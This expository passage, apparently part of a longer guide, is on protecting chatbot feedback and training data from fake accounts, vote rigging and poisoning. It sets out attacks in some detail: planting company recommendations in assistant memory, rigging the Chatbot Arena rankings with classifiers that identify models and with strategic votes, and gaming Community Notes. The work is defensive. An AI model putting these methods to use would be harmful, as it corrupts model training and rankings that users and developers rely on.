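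Most assistants let users see and delete stored entries, and a company's security staff can search emails and chat messages for links that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". But each user has to suspect something first. The operator can help by asking users to confirm before it saves an instruction that arrived through a link, and by showing them when a stored entry has influenced a recommendation.

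Personal memory can also affect the shared model if the developer trains on conversations it has influenced. For example, an attacker might plant the same company in the assistant's memories of 5,000 users, some of whom then upvote answers that recommend it. A search for fake accounts would find nothing, because the votes are sincere and come from real, unconnected accounts. Training on those votes would teach the shared model to recommend the company to everyone. To prevent this, an operator can record which stored entries influenced each answer and exclude from training any answer that relied on an entry from an outside link.

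## Making fake accounts expensive

A developer can limit how much each person contributes to training, but in practice the limit applies to each account, and one person may run hundreds. The limit then restricts honest people, most of whom have one account, far more than it restricts an attacker.

### Why accounts can't prove that people are different

The term "Sybil attack" comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002). Douceur concluded that, in practice, members of a computer network can't tell whether two distant identities belong to different participants when no authority vouches for them.

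His model's assumptions favor the defenders. Every participant can broadcast to all the others, every message arrives within a fixed time, nobody can jam the network, and everyone can use secure cryptography. A participant deciding whether to accept a new identity can test that identity directly or rely on ones the participant has already accepted.

A direct test has to demand something that one participant couldn't do twice at once, such as solving a hard puzzle within a minute. But an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ participants. If the puzzle is easy enough for a cheap phone, a computer 50 times as fast can pass as 50 phones. And if the tests happen at different times, the attacker can pass as any number of participants by solving the puzzles one after another on the same computer.

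Relying on existing members to vouch for newcomers is no safer. If each newcomer needs *q* members to vouch for it, a group of at least *q* attackers, or a smaller group with enough computing power to pass as that many, can vouch for an unlimited number of invented members. Even one weak attacker can create multiple identities if honest members run their tests at different times. With 1,000 honest members and 10 needed to vouch for each newcomer, the attacker can present a different identity to each group of 10 and end up with 100 identities.

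These attacks fail only if everyone has nearly equal resources, all members test all identities at the same moment, and a newcomer needs more members to vouch for it than there are attackers. Douceur thinks a large network can't meet these conditions. The remaining options are to rely on a trusted authority or to accept some Sybil accounts and limit their number through cost. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that only a trusted authority could eliminate the problem, and that it would have to ensure each person gets exactly one identity. Douceur doesn't explain how to do this.

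A chatbot company is better placed than Douceur's network because it decides who gets an account. But it still doesn't know who is behind each account, so it usually relies on records from phone companies, banks or governments. Douceur warns that relying on outside systems this way can fail when somebody changes them for unrelated reasons. His example is a proposed privacy feature for internet addresses, which would have weakened a storage system that used addresses to tell machines apart.

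### What each barrier costs, and whom

A good barrier requires something that honest users already have and an attacker would have to buy hundreds of times. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) makes this point about email addresses, social media profiles and phone numbers. The barriers below are ordered roughly from least to most trouble for honest users.

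The mildest measure is to ignore ratings from new accounts, such as those less than a month old, while still letting newcomers use the chatbot. The attacker then has to wait, which should stop someone who wants to influence answers about yesterday's news. A patient attacker can open accounts and leave them idle until they are old enough. Somebody may have been doing this with the 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that Meta found. An attacker can also buy old accounts, but older fake accounts on social media cost more, according to Surfshark (2026), a company that sells privacy software.

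Rate limits restrict how much each account can do, so an attacker has to buy more accounts. Huang and colleagues suggest basing the limit on honest users' behaviour, for instance that of the median user, but a limit at the median would restrict the busier half of honest users. A less restrictive option for a chatbot developer is to let people rate as often as they like but train on only one rating per account per day.

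In the earlier example, a group casting five ratings a day from each of 200 accounts supplied 9% of all ratings and 99% of those on an obscure topic. The daily limit cuts the group to 200 ratings. If honest users still supply 10,000, the group's overall share falls to 2%, but it still supplies 200 of the 210 ratings on its topic, or 95%. Ten accounts would be enough to supply half the ratings on that topic, because honest users supply only ten.

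Requiring payment raises the cost of fake accounts much more. If a developer trains only on ratings from people who pay $20 a month, 200 accounts cost $4,000 for each month they stay active. Attackers can get around this with stolen cards or free trials, so the developer should exclude trials and count distinct payment cards as well as subscriptions. The requirement doesn't burden existing subscribers, but it prevents users of the free version from influencing how the model changes. Many of them are young or live in countries where $20 is a lot of money, so the model would learn the preferences of people who can afford a subscription.

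Phone checks, in which a service texts the user a code to type in, exclude fewer people but are cheap to evade. Someone without a phone still can't pass, a family with one phone may get only one account, and people with good reason to fear their government may not want a phone number linked to their chats.

### The price of a fake account

Sellers with large banks of SIM cards rent out phone numbers for just long enough to receive a verification code. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of these rentals for more than 500 platforms and 197 countries. The typical price in the index is about 50 cents. The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025) gives averages of $0.08 for Facebook, $0.10 for X and Instagram, and $1.02 for WhatsApp, where other users can see the number.

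Renting a number works because most services check it only once. The seller can then use the same SIM card for the next customer's account on another service, which is a version of Douceur's problem with tests that happen at different times. Trend Micro's *SMS PVA* warns that there are so many rented numbers that blocking those with a history of abuse isn't enough. A service could ask for a new code every few months, but that would lock out honest people who had changed their numbers.

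The table shows what three attacks would cost at these prices, assuming one counted rating per account per day. One attack uses ten accounts, enough to match the honest ratings on the obscure topic. Another uses the group of 200 accounts from the example. The third uses about 1,110 accounts, which could cast 33,300 ratings in a month, or 10% of the data if honest users supplied 300,000.

| Price of one account | 10 accounts | 200 accounts | 1,110 accounts |
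|---|---|---|---|
| $0.08 (phone check, Facebook) | $0.80 | $16 | $89 |
| $0.50 (typical phone check) | $5 | $100 | $555 |
| $1.02 (phone check, WhatsApp) | $10.20 | $204 | $1,132 |
| $20 (one month's subscription) | $200 | $4,000 | $22,200 |

The first three rows cover only the phone check, and a chatbot account may cost more or less than one on a social network. The attacker also needs software to run the accounts and will lose some of them. Still, even if the operator caught nine in ten accounts before they voted, the attacker could replace them and have 200 working accounts for $160 to $2,040. A phone check may well discourage pranksters, but it is very unlikely to stop a company that wants a chatbot to recommend its products.

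### Checking devices, documents and bodies

With device attestation, a chip or other protected part of a phone or computer signs a statement that the request comes from a genuine, unmodified device. An attacker then has to buy devices instead of renting phone numbers. If a used phone costs $50, 200 phones cost $10,000, though the attacker can sell them afterwards. The attacker can also reset one phone and register it again, unless the manufacturer lets the service leave a mark that survives the reset. Attestation excludes people who use library computers, very old phones or operating systems that the manufacturer hasn't approved. It also lets a few device makers decide who can take part.

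Checking a passport or other government ID makes fake accounts even more expensive and connects each account to a legal person. Attackers can still use stolen or forged documents, or pay people to lend theirs. The requirement is also disproportionate for a thumbs-up button, because hundreds of millions of people have no official document and many others would reasonably refuse to show one to a chatbot company that stores their private conversations. A theft of the company's records would expose both the documents and the conversations.

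Proof-of-personhood schemes try to show that an account belongs to a human who has no other account, ideally without revealing that person's identity. The best-known, World, scans people's irises, checks the resulting code against those of earlier users, and gives each new person a credential on their phone. To get more accounts, an attacker therefore needs more people, who might be paid to take the scan and hand over their credentials. People who live far from a scanner or won't give up biometric data can't use the scheme, and regulators in countries including Spain and Kenya have at times ordered World to stop collecting scans. Douceur's result also still applies to World, because users have to trust whoever makes and certifies the scanners.

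Another proposal is to hold "pseudonym parties", where everyone who wants a credential turns up in person at the same hour. This directly meets Douceur's requirement for simultaneous tests, since nobody can attend in two towns at once. But it excludes anyone who is ill, working or caring for a child at that hour.

None of these schemes stops an attacker from recruiting real people. Paying 200 people a dollar each to vote would cost about the same as renting 200 numbers for WhatsApp. Hacked accounts, such as those spammers used to vote "not spam", would also pass any check their real owners had already passed.

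### Using friendships to find fake accounts

Some defences use the connections between accounts instead of checking each account individually. An attacker can create a million fake accounts and link them to one another with little effort, but a real person has to accept any link to them. If few people accept, the network contains a large group of real accounts and a large group of fake ones, with few links between the two.

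SybilGuard, which Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues published in 2006, and its successor SybilLimit (2008) rely on fake accounts having few links to real ones. A trusted account and a new one each send out random walks, which move from friend to friend. The system accepts the new account if its walks meet those of the trusted account in the required way. Because there are few links, walks that start from real accounts seldom reach fake ones, which limits how many fake accounts can get in.

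Suppose a million real people have 20 friends each, which makes 20 million link ends. If 1,000 links lead to fake accounts, a random walk has a 0.005% chance of crossing into the fake region at each step and about a 0.1% chance over 20 steps. With 200,000 such links, the chance is 1% per step and about 18% over 20 steps. In simulations of a million-person network, SybilGuard let in roughly 2,000 fake accounts for every link to the fake region. SybilLimit reduced this to about 10.

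Real networks often don't fit the method's assumptions. One assumption is that walks spread quickly through the whole region of real users. If they don't, the system may reject honest people in remote parts of that region. Mohaisen, Yun and Kim (2010) measured real social networks and found that walks spread much more slowly than the designers had assumed. Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011) studied known fake accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network, and found that most were linked to real users and few to one another. Enough real users had accepted friend requests from strangers that the fake accounts didn't form a separate region.

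Most chatbots also have no friendship network to examine. Meta could perhaps use the one on Facebook, but people who don't use social media would then look suspicious because they have few friends there.

### Rigging votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that ranks language models by public vote. A user types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the user picks the better answer before seeing the names. Two research teams measured how many votes it would take to rig the ranking. Both used simulations built from about 1.7 million real votes, so they didn't affect the live site.

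The attacker first has to work out which model wrote each answer. Asking the models who they are works well, but Arena discards votes when an answer contains a model's name. Huang and colleagues instead collected 50 answers from each model to each of 200 prompts and trained simple classifiers on the words each model used. With the best prompts, such as maths problems or questions in other languages, the classifiers recognised the target model more than 95% of the time. Collecting the answers cost at most $440.

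The simulated attacker then voted for the target whenever it seemed to appear:

| Change in rank | Votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker wasted most of the prompts because the target model seldom appeared. Moving a model one place usually took fewer than 1,000 votes, although two of the moves near the top took 1,236 and 3,125. Low-ranked models were easier to move, partly because they had fewer honest votes.

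Huang and colleagues express the attacker's total cost as:

cost = ⌈*N*/*m*⌉ × (price of an account) + *N* × (price of an action) + (price of the classifiers)

*N* is the number of actions, *m* is the most that one account may take, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Without limits or other defences, an attacker needs only one account and spends about $440. If each account costs 50 cents and may submit 20 prompts, moving from 5th to 4th takes 900 accounts and costs $890, while moving from 5th to 1st takes 10,300 accounts and costs $5,590. These totals leave out the price of each action, such as paying a service to solve CAPTCHAs.

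Huang and colleagues suggest that Arena could also discount repeated prompts. The attacker would then need a new classifier for every prompt, at about $2.20 each, and moving from 5th to 4th would cost around $40,000. The second study suggests that this estimate, which makes discounting look much better than phone checks, is too high. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to distinguish 25 models, and it was right almost 80% of the time on prompts that weren't in its training data.

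Min and colleagues also found that an attacker can waste fewer prompts by using votes between two other models to help the target. Arena calculates all the ratings together, assuming that the chance of model *i* beating model *j* is 1/(1 + e^(−(*Q*ᵢ − *Q*ⱼ)/*s*)), where *Q* is a model's rating and *s* sets the scale. If the model just above the target loses to a third model, its rating falls and the target may overtake it. An attacker who voted strategically in every battle raised the target by about ten places with 20,000 votes, while one who voted only for the target raised it by about four. (Min and colleagues count every battle as a vote, so their vote counts are comparable to the prompt counts in the table above.) That test assumed that the attacker knew every model's identity. In a more realistic test with 25 models, strategic voting gained about three to five places.

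### Which defences worked

Both teams tested ways of spotting dishonest voters. Huang and colleagues calculated how likely an honest user would be to cast each of an account's votes, then added up the logarithms of those probabilities and multiplied the sum by −2 to get a score. They flagged the account if fewer than 1% of simulated honest users scored as high. This caught attackers who voted at random when the target was absent, but not those who copied the public ranking. It would also wrongly flag about 1% of honest users, or nearly 4,800 of the 477,000 people in the data.

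One defense against attackers who copy the ranking is to show each user a slightly altered version, so that anyone who follows it too closely can be detected. Larger alterations catch more attackers but make the ranking less accurate for everyone who reads it.

Min and colleagues had similar trouble with detection. When their strategic attacker cast about a fifth of the votes normally, the detection rate fell to 20% and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. They also tried discarding individual votes that contradicted the models' past results, which should work however many accounts the attacker has. Even at the strictest setting, the target model still rose by six or seven places. This filter also discards honest votes for a model that people had previously underrated.

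Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and detection of suspicious users before it worked with Huang and colleagues, and was then adding login and Google's reCAPTCHA test. It told them it knew of no attempts to rig the ranking. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, had published its method for identifying unusual users, which lets outsiders check it but also lets attackers practise against it.

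Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a new model joins the ranking. 100 rigged votes would be 10% of that minimum. Arena also shows new models more often, so an attacker would need fewer prompts to reach one. Under the same policy, Arena shares conversation data with developers who test unreleased models, to help them improve those models. If the developers train on the votes, rigging could affect the models as well as the ranking.

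According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the ranking began including votes from ordinary chats that the site converts into battles on 12 May 2026, which has substantially increased the number of daily votes. Extra honest votes should make rigging harder, but perhaps not by much. In Min and colleagues' simulation, 100,000 honest votes cast during the attack lowered the target by only about one place.

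## Deciding how much each contributor counts

Some attackers will get accounts even when accounts are hard to get, so an operator also has to decide how much each account's feedback counts. Before training, the operator multiplies each person's feedback by a number called their contributor weight. This weight can depend on how much the person contributes, how often they agree with others, or how often they turn out to be right.

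### Caps and shrinking weights

The simplest rule is a cap, such as counting one rating per account per day. Bursztein recommended such a cap or weights that shrink as someone contributes more, so that a small group of users or internet addresses can't supply much of the training data. He also warned against giving too much weight to users' reports of a classifier's mistakes.

Suppose an account's first rating counts as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on. A hundred ratings from one account then count as 5.2. Unlike a strict cap, this gives some weight to every rating from an enthusiastic honest user. But an attacker who spreads the same hundred ratings evenly over ten accounts gets a total of 29, and one who uses a hundred accounts gets the full 100.

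The effect of a cap also depends on what it covers. In the earlier example, a daily cap still left 200 fake accounts with 95% of the ratings on an obscure topic. If the operator instead counts each account once per topic per month, the fake accounts supply 200 ratings and honest users about 300 (ten a day), assuming the honest ratings come from different people. The attackers' share falls to 40%. This works only if the operator can reliably sort conversations by topic, and attackers will look for wordings that it sorts wrongly.

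### Weights learned from agreement

Caps treat a careful rater and a careless one alike. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for telling them apart without knowing any correct answers. It works roughly like this:

1. Take the majority answer to each question as provisionally correct.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy by comparing their answers with the provisional ones.
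3. Work out again how likely each answer is to be correct, giving the more accurate raters more weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The full model estimates separate error rates for each correct answer, so it can recognise someone who calls everything rude. In the simplest case there are two equally likely answers, and a rater who is right with probability *p* gets this weight:

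weight = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of ln 9 = 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets ln 1.5 = 0.41. If the better rater says "accurate" and five of the 60% raters say "inaccurate", the five have a total weight of 2.03 and lose. A sixth brings their total to 2.43, which is enough to outvote the better rater. A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of zero because their votes contain no information.

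The formula assumes that raters err independently. Accounts controlled by one person don't, and their agreement makes them look accurate. Suppose seven accounts judge a long list of answers. Four belong to honest people who are right 80% of the time, and an attacker controls the other three. The attacker uses all three to vote truthfully on half the list and falsely on the other half.

When the attacker lies, a mistake by just one honest person gives the lie a majority, and this happens 59% of the time. The attacker's accounts therefore match the majority answer 79% of the time, and the honest people match it 71% of the time. These rates give each of the attacker's accounts a weight of 1.35 and each honest person a weight of 0.87, so the attacker's three accounts (4.1 in total) outvote the four honest people (3.5) even when all four agree. In the next round, every provisional answer is the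 attacker's. The attacker's accounts match all of these answers, while the honest people match only half and get a weight of zero.

An attacker with a minority of the accounts can take complete control of the answer used to judge raters, and the operator will see only a few excellent raters and several useless ones. The operator can look for accounts that make the same mistakes and count them as one, but a mistake here is any departure from that answer, which the attacker may already control.

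*Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) tested several methods by adding simulated workers who all gave the same randomly chosen label for each task, until harmful labels made up half the data. Plain majority voting performed worse than a version that corrects for how likely each worker was to label a task. However, the simulated workers labelled every task, which this correction should penalise, whereas an attacker with more accounts could have each one label fewer tasks.

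Attackers can also calculate which answers to give. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) treats this as an optimisation problem, in which malicious workers pick the numerical values that cause the largest errors on targeted items. These values substantially increased the errors of methods that estimate the truth from many people's answers.

### Weights earned against trusted answers

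An operator can avoid the circularity by checking raters against answers from a trusted source. Crowdsourcing companies mix "golden tasks", whose answers they already know, into the regular work. Golden tasks test the raters, unlike a golden set, which tests the model. They are expensive to write and usually scarce. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022), a survey, describes an online framework that addresses this shortage and stayed accurate under strategic attacks by Sybil workers.

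A few golden tasks give only a rough estimate of one person's accuracy. Someone who gets 18 of 20 right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from about 70% to 97%. Golden tasks also have to look like ordinary work, because an attacker who can recognise them will answer them honestly and lie on the rest.

The influence limiter, which Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami introduced in 2007 for systems that recommend things like books and films, gives a mathematical guarantee. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, explain that it records how each rating changes the prediction for a particular person. When that person later rates the item, the system can tell whether the earlier rating made the prediction better or worse. It then limits each rater's influence on the next item by this rule:

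greatest possible harm ≤ net good done so far + *c*/*n*

The operator chooses *n*, the number of fake identities to guard against, and *c*, the total harm it will accept from all of them. Each identity can do at most *c*/*n* more harm than good, so *n* of them can do at most *c*. With *c* = 1 and *n* = 1,000, a new account can do 0.001 units of harm before it has helped anybody. This limit holds whatever the share of honest raters. Raters also gain the most influence under this rule by rating honestly.

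The drawback is that the system ignores much of what honest newcomers contribute. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater is at most of order log(*n*/*c*), and that no method with the same guarantee can do fundamentally better in the worst case. The loss is logarithmic because influence can grow by a percentage with each useful rating. If each one raised a person's influence by half, it would take about 17 ratings to get from 0.001 to 1. Guarding against a million fake identities instead of a thousand would raise that to 34. The loss grows slowly but without limit, so a system that had to resist unlimited fake accounts would have to ignore everyone.

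No single person's later rating can settle whether a chatbot's answer was good, but trusted reviewers could judge a sample of answers after users have voted. The guarantee covers only the immediate effect of a rating, so an attacker may still be able to mislead later raters or shift later predictions. It also limits only the net harm across all items, so an account could earn a lot of credit on easy maths questions and use it all on one false medical claim. Keeping separate credit for each subject would prevent that, but honest people would then have to start from nothing in every subject.

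### Agreement across viewpoints

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, asks for a different kind of evidence. Users write short notes about misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The system models each rating *r* as:

*r* = μ + *i*(user) + *i*(note) + *f*(user) × *f*(note)

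- μ is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful, about 0.17.
- *i*(user) is how generous this user is compared with others.
- *i*(note) is how helpful the note seems after allowing for everything else.
- *f*(user) and *f*(note) are positions on a scale of viewpoints, which usually corresponds to political left and right. Their product is positive when the user and the note are on the same side.

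The system finds the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty on large values. The penalty is five times as strong on the *i* terms as on the *f* terms, so the fit attributes support to shared viewpoint where possible. A note needs an *i*(note) above 0.40 to appear. The table applies the formula to raters of average generosity at positions −0.5 and +0.5, keeping the raters' own values fixed.

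| Who rates the note | *i*(note) | Does it appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Only one side, and everyone says "helpful" | 0.35 | No |
| One side says "helpful", the other "not helpful" | 0.29 | No |
| Both sides say "helpful" | 0.72 | Yes |

In the one-sided case, the result is the same for ten raters or ten thousand, so adding fake accounts on one political side doesn't help an attacker. The attacker must first make the fake accounts appear to disagree with each other. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) showed in *Gaming Consensus* that this is possible, because the system infers viewpoints entirely from past ratings. In a simulation on real data, 100 fake accounts each rated 100 existing notes, and the system placed their viewpoints between −0.4 and 0.4. If such accounts then all support one note, their support looks like agreement between opponents.

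According to the paper's abstract, fewer than ten ratings could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold. That figure assumes accounts at positions from −1 to 1, and it fell to 7.0% with the range the simulated accounts actually reached. The attack worked best on notes already close to the threshold. With fewer than ten ratings, it never worked on notes that honest users had clearly rejected.

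Selvam and colleagues put the cost at about $30 per note, nearly all of it for ten accounts with phone numbers from trusted carriers. They also found a flaw that lets a "not helpful" rating raise a note's score. The calculation in effect draws a line through the ratings and takes its height at the political centre as the score. If all the raters are on the moderate left and like the note, a "not helpful" rating from someone on the far left tilts the line and raises its height at the centre.

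These results come from the core formula, and X has other protections. It looks for accounts that often rate the same notes, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side. Following this research, X began comparing the overall score with the score from people it had asked to rate, and holding back notes where the two differ too much. If 1% of users were eligible to rate each note, an attacker would need a hundred times as many accounts, at a cost of about $3,000. The researchers did not test the attack on the live site. Several of them work on Community Notes, so they know the system well but aren't independent judges of the fix.

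Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, studied attempts to suppress good notes by running X's published algorithm on simulated ratings by 10,750 people. When about 12% of raters consistently marked good notes as unhelpful, no good notes appeared. A filter is supposed to remove raters who disagree too often with the final verdicts, but by then the bad raters were determining the verdicts, as in the seven-account example. When about 20% of raters targeted only notes with one political slant, they suppressed all the good notes with that slant and left the others alone. In more polarised populations, as few as 5% came close to doing so.

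On the real system, 12% would be about 138,000 raters, so suppressing every good note would take a huge campaign. Selvam and colleagues' attack needs only a handful of accounts because it targets one note. Even when every rater was honest, over 40% of helpful notes did not appear in most of the conditions that Truong and colleagues simulated.

The formula would be difficult to adapt to a chatbot because it can place people on a scale only if many of them rate the same things, and two chatbot users seldom see the same answer. A campaign for a brand of phone also doesn't divide people by politics. Inviting ratings would be easier to adapt. If a developer asked 1,000 of its million users, chosen at random, to rate certain answers, 200 fake accounts would together receive an average of 0.2 invitations. If invited and volunteered ratings on a subject differed widely, the developer would have good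 reason to investigate before training on either.

### When honest raters exaggerate

The attackers so far have been fake contributors or people who lied as part of a plan, but ordinary people may also exaggerate their preferences to get the model they want. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) ask when people benefit from reporting their preferences honestly. They call a training method strategyproof if nobody can get a better result for themselves by misreporting, whatever the others report.

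They use an example with two raters to show that existing methods fail this test. In concrete terms, Ann cares only about brevity and Ben only about sources. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, and answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on sources. If both raters are honest, A wins with a combined value of 1.0 to B's 0.75. If Ann pretends to dislike sources as much as she likes brevity, her reported value for A drops to zero. B then wins by 0.75 to 0.5, and Ann gets the answer she prefers. In the worst case, one such rater can make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

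Taking a median instead of an average removes much of the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose five people want answers of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 900 words. The average is 380, and the last person can raise it to 900 by claiming to want 3,500. The median is 300 and stays there however much that person exaggerates.

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend this to many features at once. Their method estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature, and picks the model that does best under cautious assumptions about the estimates. Honest reporting is then nearly the best choice for a rater, provided the developer can adjust every feature independently. A model that can't cite more sources without writing longer answers would not meet this condition. The proof also assumes that a rater's satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features.

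Without such a condition, the price is severe. Any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, give *k* raters only 1/*k* of the satisfaction that the best model would give them. With ten raters, that is a tenth. The reason is an old theorem about elections, by which every strategyproof voting rule either lets one voter decide or ignores all but two options. With the condition, the loss is much smaller and shrinks as data accumulates. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are:

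gain from lying ≤ κ√(*d*/*n*)

loss of accuracy ≤ √(*d*/*k*) + κ*k*√(*d*/*n*)

Here *d* is the number of features, *n* is the number of comparisons from each rater, and κ measures how poorly those comparisons cover the possible models. The two formulas use slightly different versions of κ. The first part of the loss is the difference between a median and an average, and it halves when the number of raters, *k*, quadruples. The second part comes from estimating each rater's preferences, and it grows with *k*. Keeping it constant when *k* doubles requires four times as many comparisons from each rater.

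That works well for a company with fifty paid raters who each judge thousands of answers, but very badly for a chatbot with millions of users who each vote twice a year. The guarantee also covers only one person, acting alone, who lies about a fixed set of examples, whereas chatbot users choose their own prompts and may have many accounts. In the word-count example, six fake accounts that all ask for 900 words would outnumber the five people and move the median to 900.

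### Attacks on reputation

Once a contributor's weight depends on their record, attackers have a reason to target that record. The table lists common methods, what an operator can do about each, and why that may not be enough.

| Attack | Countermeasure | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Build trust, then betray it | Make weight fall faster than it rises; keep separate records for each subject | One betrayal may be all the attacker needs |
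| Abandon a bad identity and start again | Give every new account a low weight | Honest newcomers count for less |
| Buy or hack an old account | Lower the weight after a sudden change of device, country or subjects | People also buy phones, move house and take up hobbies |
| Pay respected users to lie | Check a sample of everybody's ratings | The checks cost staff time |
| Copy others' good work | Give credit only for judgements made before the answer is public | Attackers may predict the answer |

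Paying respected users for fake reviews is an established business. *Smoke Screener or Straight Shooter* (2017) describes organisations that sold fake reviews on Dianping, a Chinese review site. Their leaders advertised for workers on social media, assigned tasks and guided the writing. They particularly wanted highly ranked users because their reviews had more impact. Checking whether an account had changed owners would not detect this, since the original owners keep their accounts.

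Oostendorp and Sami, in *The Copied Item Injection Attack*, studied copying highly rated posts on the discussion site Slashdot as a low-effort way to gain influence. Someone who rates a chatbot's answers could gain influence in a similar way by always voting with the majority until the account has a good record.

Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru (2009), in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, point out that making a system harder to attack tends to make it less welcoming to newcomers and to people who have improved their behaviour. The choice of signals involves a similar trade-off. If a system counts only positive feedback, nobody can damage a rival with false complaints, but honest users can't warn others about someone who promotes himself. A developer who trained only on thumbs-up votes would face the same problem, because users could not vote against a planted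 claim.

### Giving new accounts a low weight

Suppose the operator gives accounts less than a month old a weight of 0.05. The 200 fake accounts in the example, each with one counted vote per day, then carry the same weight as 200 × 0.05 = 10 honest votes. That is 0.1% of the 10,000 honest ratings across the whole service. On the obscure topic, it equals the ten honest ratings, so the attackers' share falls from 95% to 50%.

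This is a big improvement, but half the votes on a topic is still a lot. If two of the ten honest raters are also new, the honest total falls to 8.1 and the attackers have 55%. Another 200 accounts, for about $100, would give them about two-thirds of the votes. After a month, the original accounts are no longer new, and the attackers are back at 95%. An operator should therefore base each rater's weight on a record of useful ratings, with account age as a minimum requirement.

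Combining weak defences helps more than tightening one of them. If each account also counts only once per topic per month, the attackers' votes have a total weight of 10 against roughly 300 honest votes, or about 3%. The absolute amount of poison matters too. Without the monthly cap, 200 votes a day at a weight of 0.05 add up to the equivalent of 300 full votes over a month, which is more than the 200 that Hilel and colleagues used in their main experiment.

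### Who loses influence

Most people with new accounts are not attackers, including teenagers, people who have just bought their first phone, and everyone in a country where the service has recently launched. If new accounts had a weight of 0.05, 100,000 users in that country would count only as much as 5,000 established users elsewhere during the first month, when the model probably needs their corrections most. The operator could set each account's weight by comparing it with other accounts in the same country, or let newcomers earn full weight quickly by answering golden tasks in their own language.

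Minorities have a more lasting problem, because weights based on agreement treat honest disagreement as error. Suppose 10% of raters come from a community whose view differs from the majority's on a fifth of questions, and everybody expresses their own group's view 90% of the time. Members of the community then agree with the majority answer 74% of the time, against 90% for everyone else. Under the Dawid–Skene formula their weight is 1.05 instead of 2.20, so they have only 5% of the influence. The lower weight applies to every question, including the four-fifths on which the two groups agree.

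Requiring agreement across viewpoints doesn't necessarily protect minorities, because Community Notes places viewpoints on only one scale. The requirement protects people on either side of the main political divide, but a religious or linguistic minority may not be on a recognisable side. Selvam and colleagues warn that adding more scales could make the system require agreement between people who differ in something trivial, such as their taste in jokes.

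In theory, a reputation system can serve groups with incompatible tastes. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* proposes a method whose guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, however many users there are. But in that setting, people choose whom to deal with, so each group can rely on its own members. Users of a shared chatbot all get the same model weights, so when their preferences conflict, some must prevail over others unless the developer offers separate versions or settings.

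An operator can avoid some of the damage by scoring raters only on questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a medicine is safe for cats, and not on questions like whether a joke is funny. Before every update, the operator should also compare each language or region's share of the raters with its share of the total weight. If the two differ a lot, the group's ratings need the same second review as rejected abuse reports.

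## Filtering conversations and ratings before training

An attacker whose accounts look trustworthy may still be detectable from what they write and rate, so operators can filter the conversations and ratings themselves before training on them. Meta did the best-documented work on this in 2022 and 2023, using models that are now old. Its results show why filtering helps and which attackers it misses.

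### Scoring single labels or whole users

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduces SafetyMix, a benchmark in which a classifier must learn to tell safe messages from unsafe ones when half of the people labelling them are trolls. The researchers took 30,000 messages written by paid workers, with half of the messages deliberately hard to classify, and assigned about ten to each invented user. Each experiment used only 200 training examples, or about 20 users.

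The filter had to learn from the same data that it was cleaning:

1. Split the data into parts, and train a model on all but one of them.
2. Have that model predict the labels in the remaining part, and treat a user's label as suspicious if the model disagrees. Repeat for each part.
3. Delete the suspicious labels (per-example removal), or delete everything from users with too many of them (per-user removal). A combined method deletes the worst users and then the suspicious labels of everyone else.
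4. Train the final classifier on what is left.

The table gives the final classifier's error rate for each kind of troll. With honest users only, it was 4%.

| Kind of troll | Behaviour | No filter | Per-example | Per-user | Combined | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Flips 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| Master | Same, on hard messages | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
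| Safe | Calls everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Unsafe | Calls everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Lazy | Labels mostly at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Gaslight | Writes hard unsafe messages and calls them safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

In Ju and colleagues' results, removing whole users never did better than removing single labels, probably because it also threw away the trolls' correct labels. Their conclusion that user-based methods work best does hold for the combined method.

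A user's other labels help distinguish trolls from honest people. Suppose the checking model is wrong 20% of the time. It then disagrees with 20% of an honest person's labels, so one disagreement is weak evidence of trolling. But over ten labels, an honest person has only a 0.6% chance of six or more disagreements, while a troll who flips 80% of labels has an 81% chance. This method doesn't help if the attacker uses each account only once.

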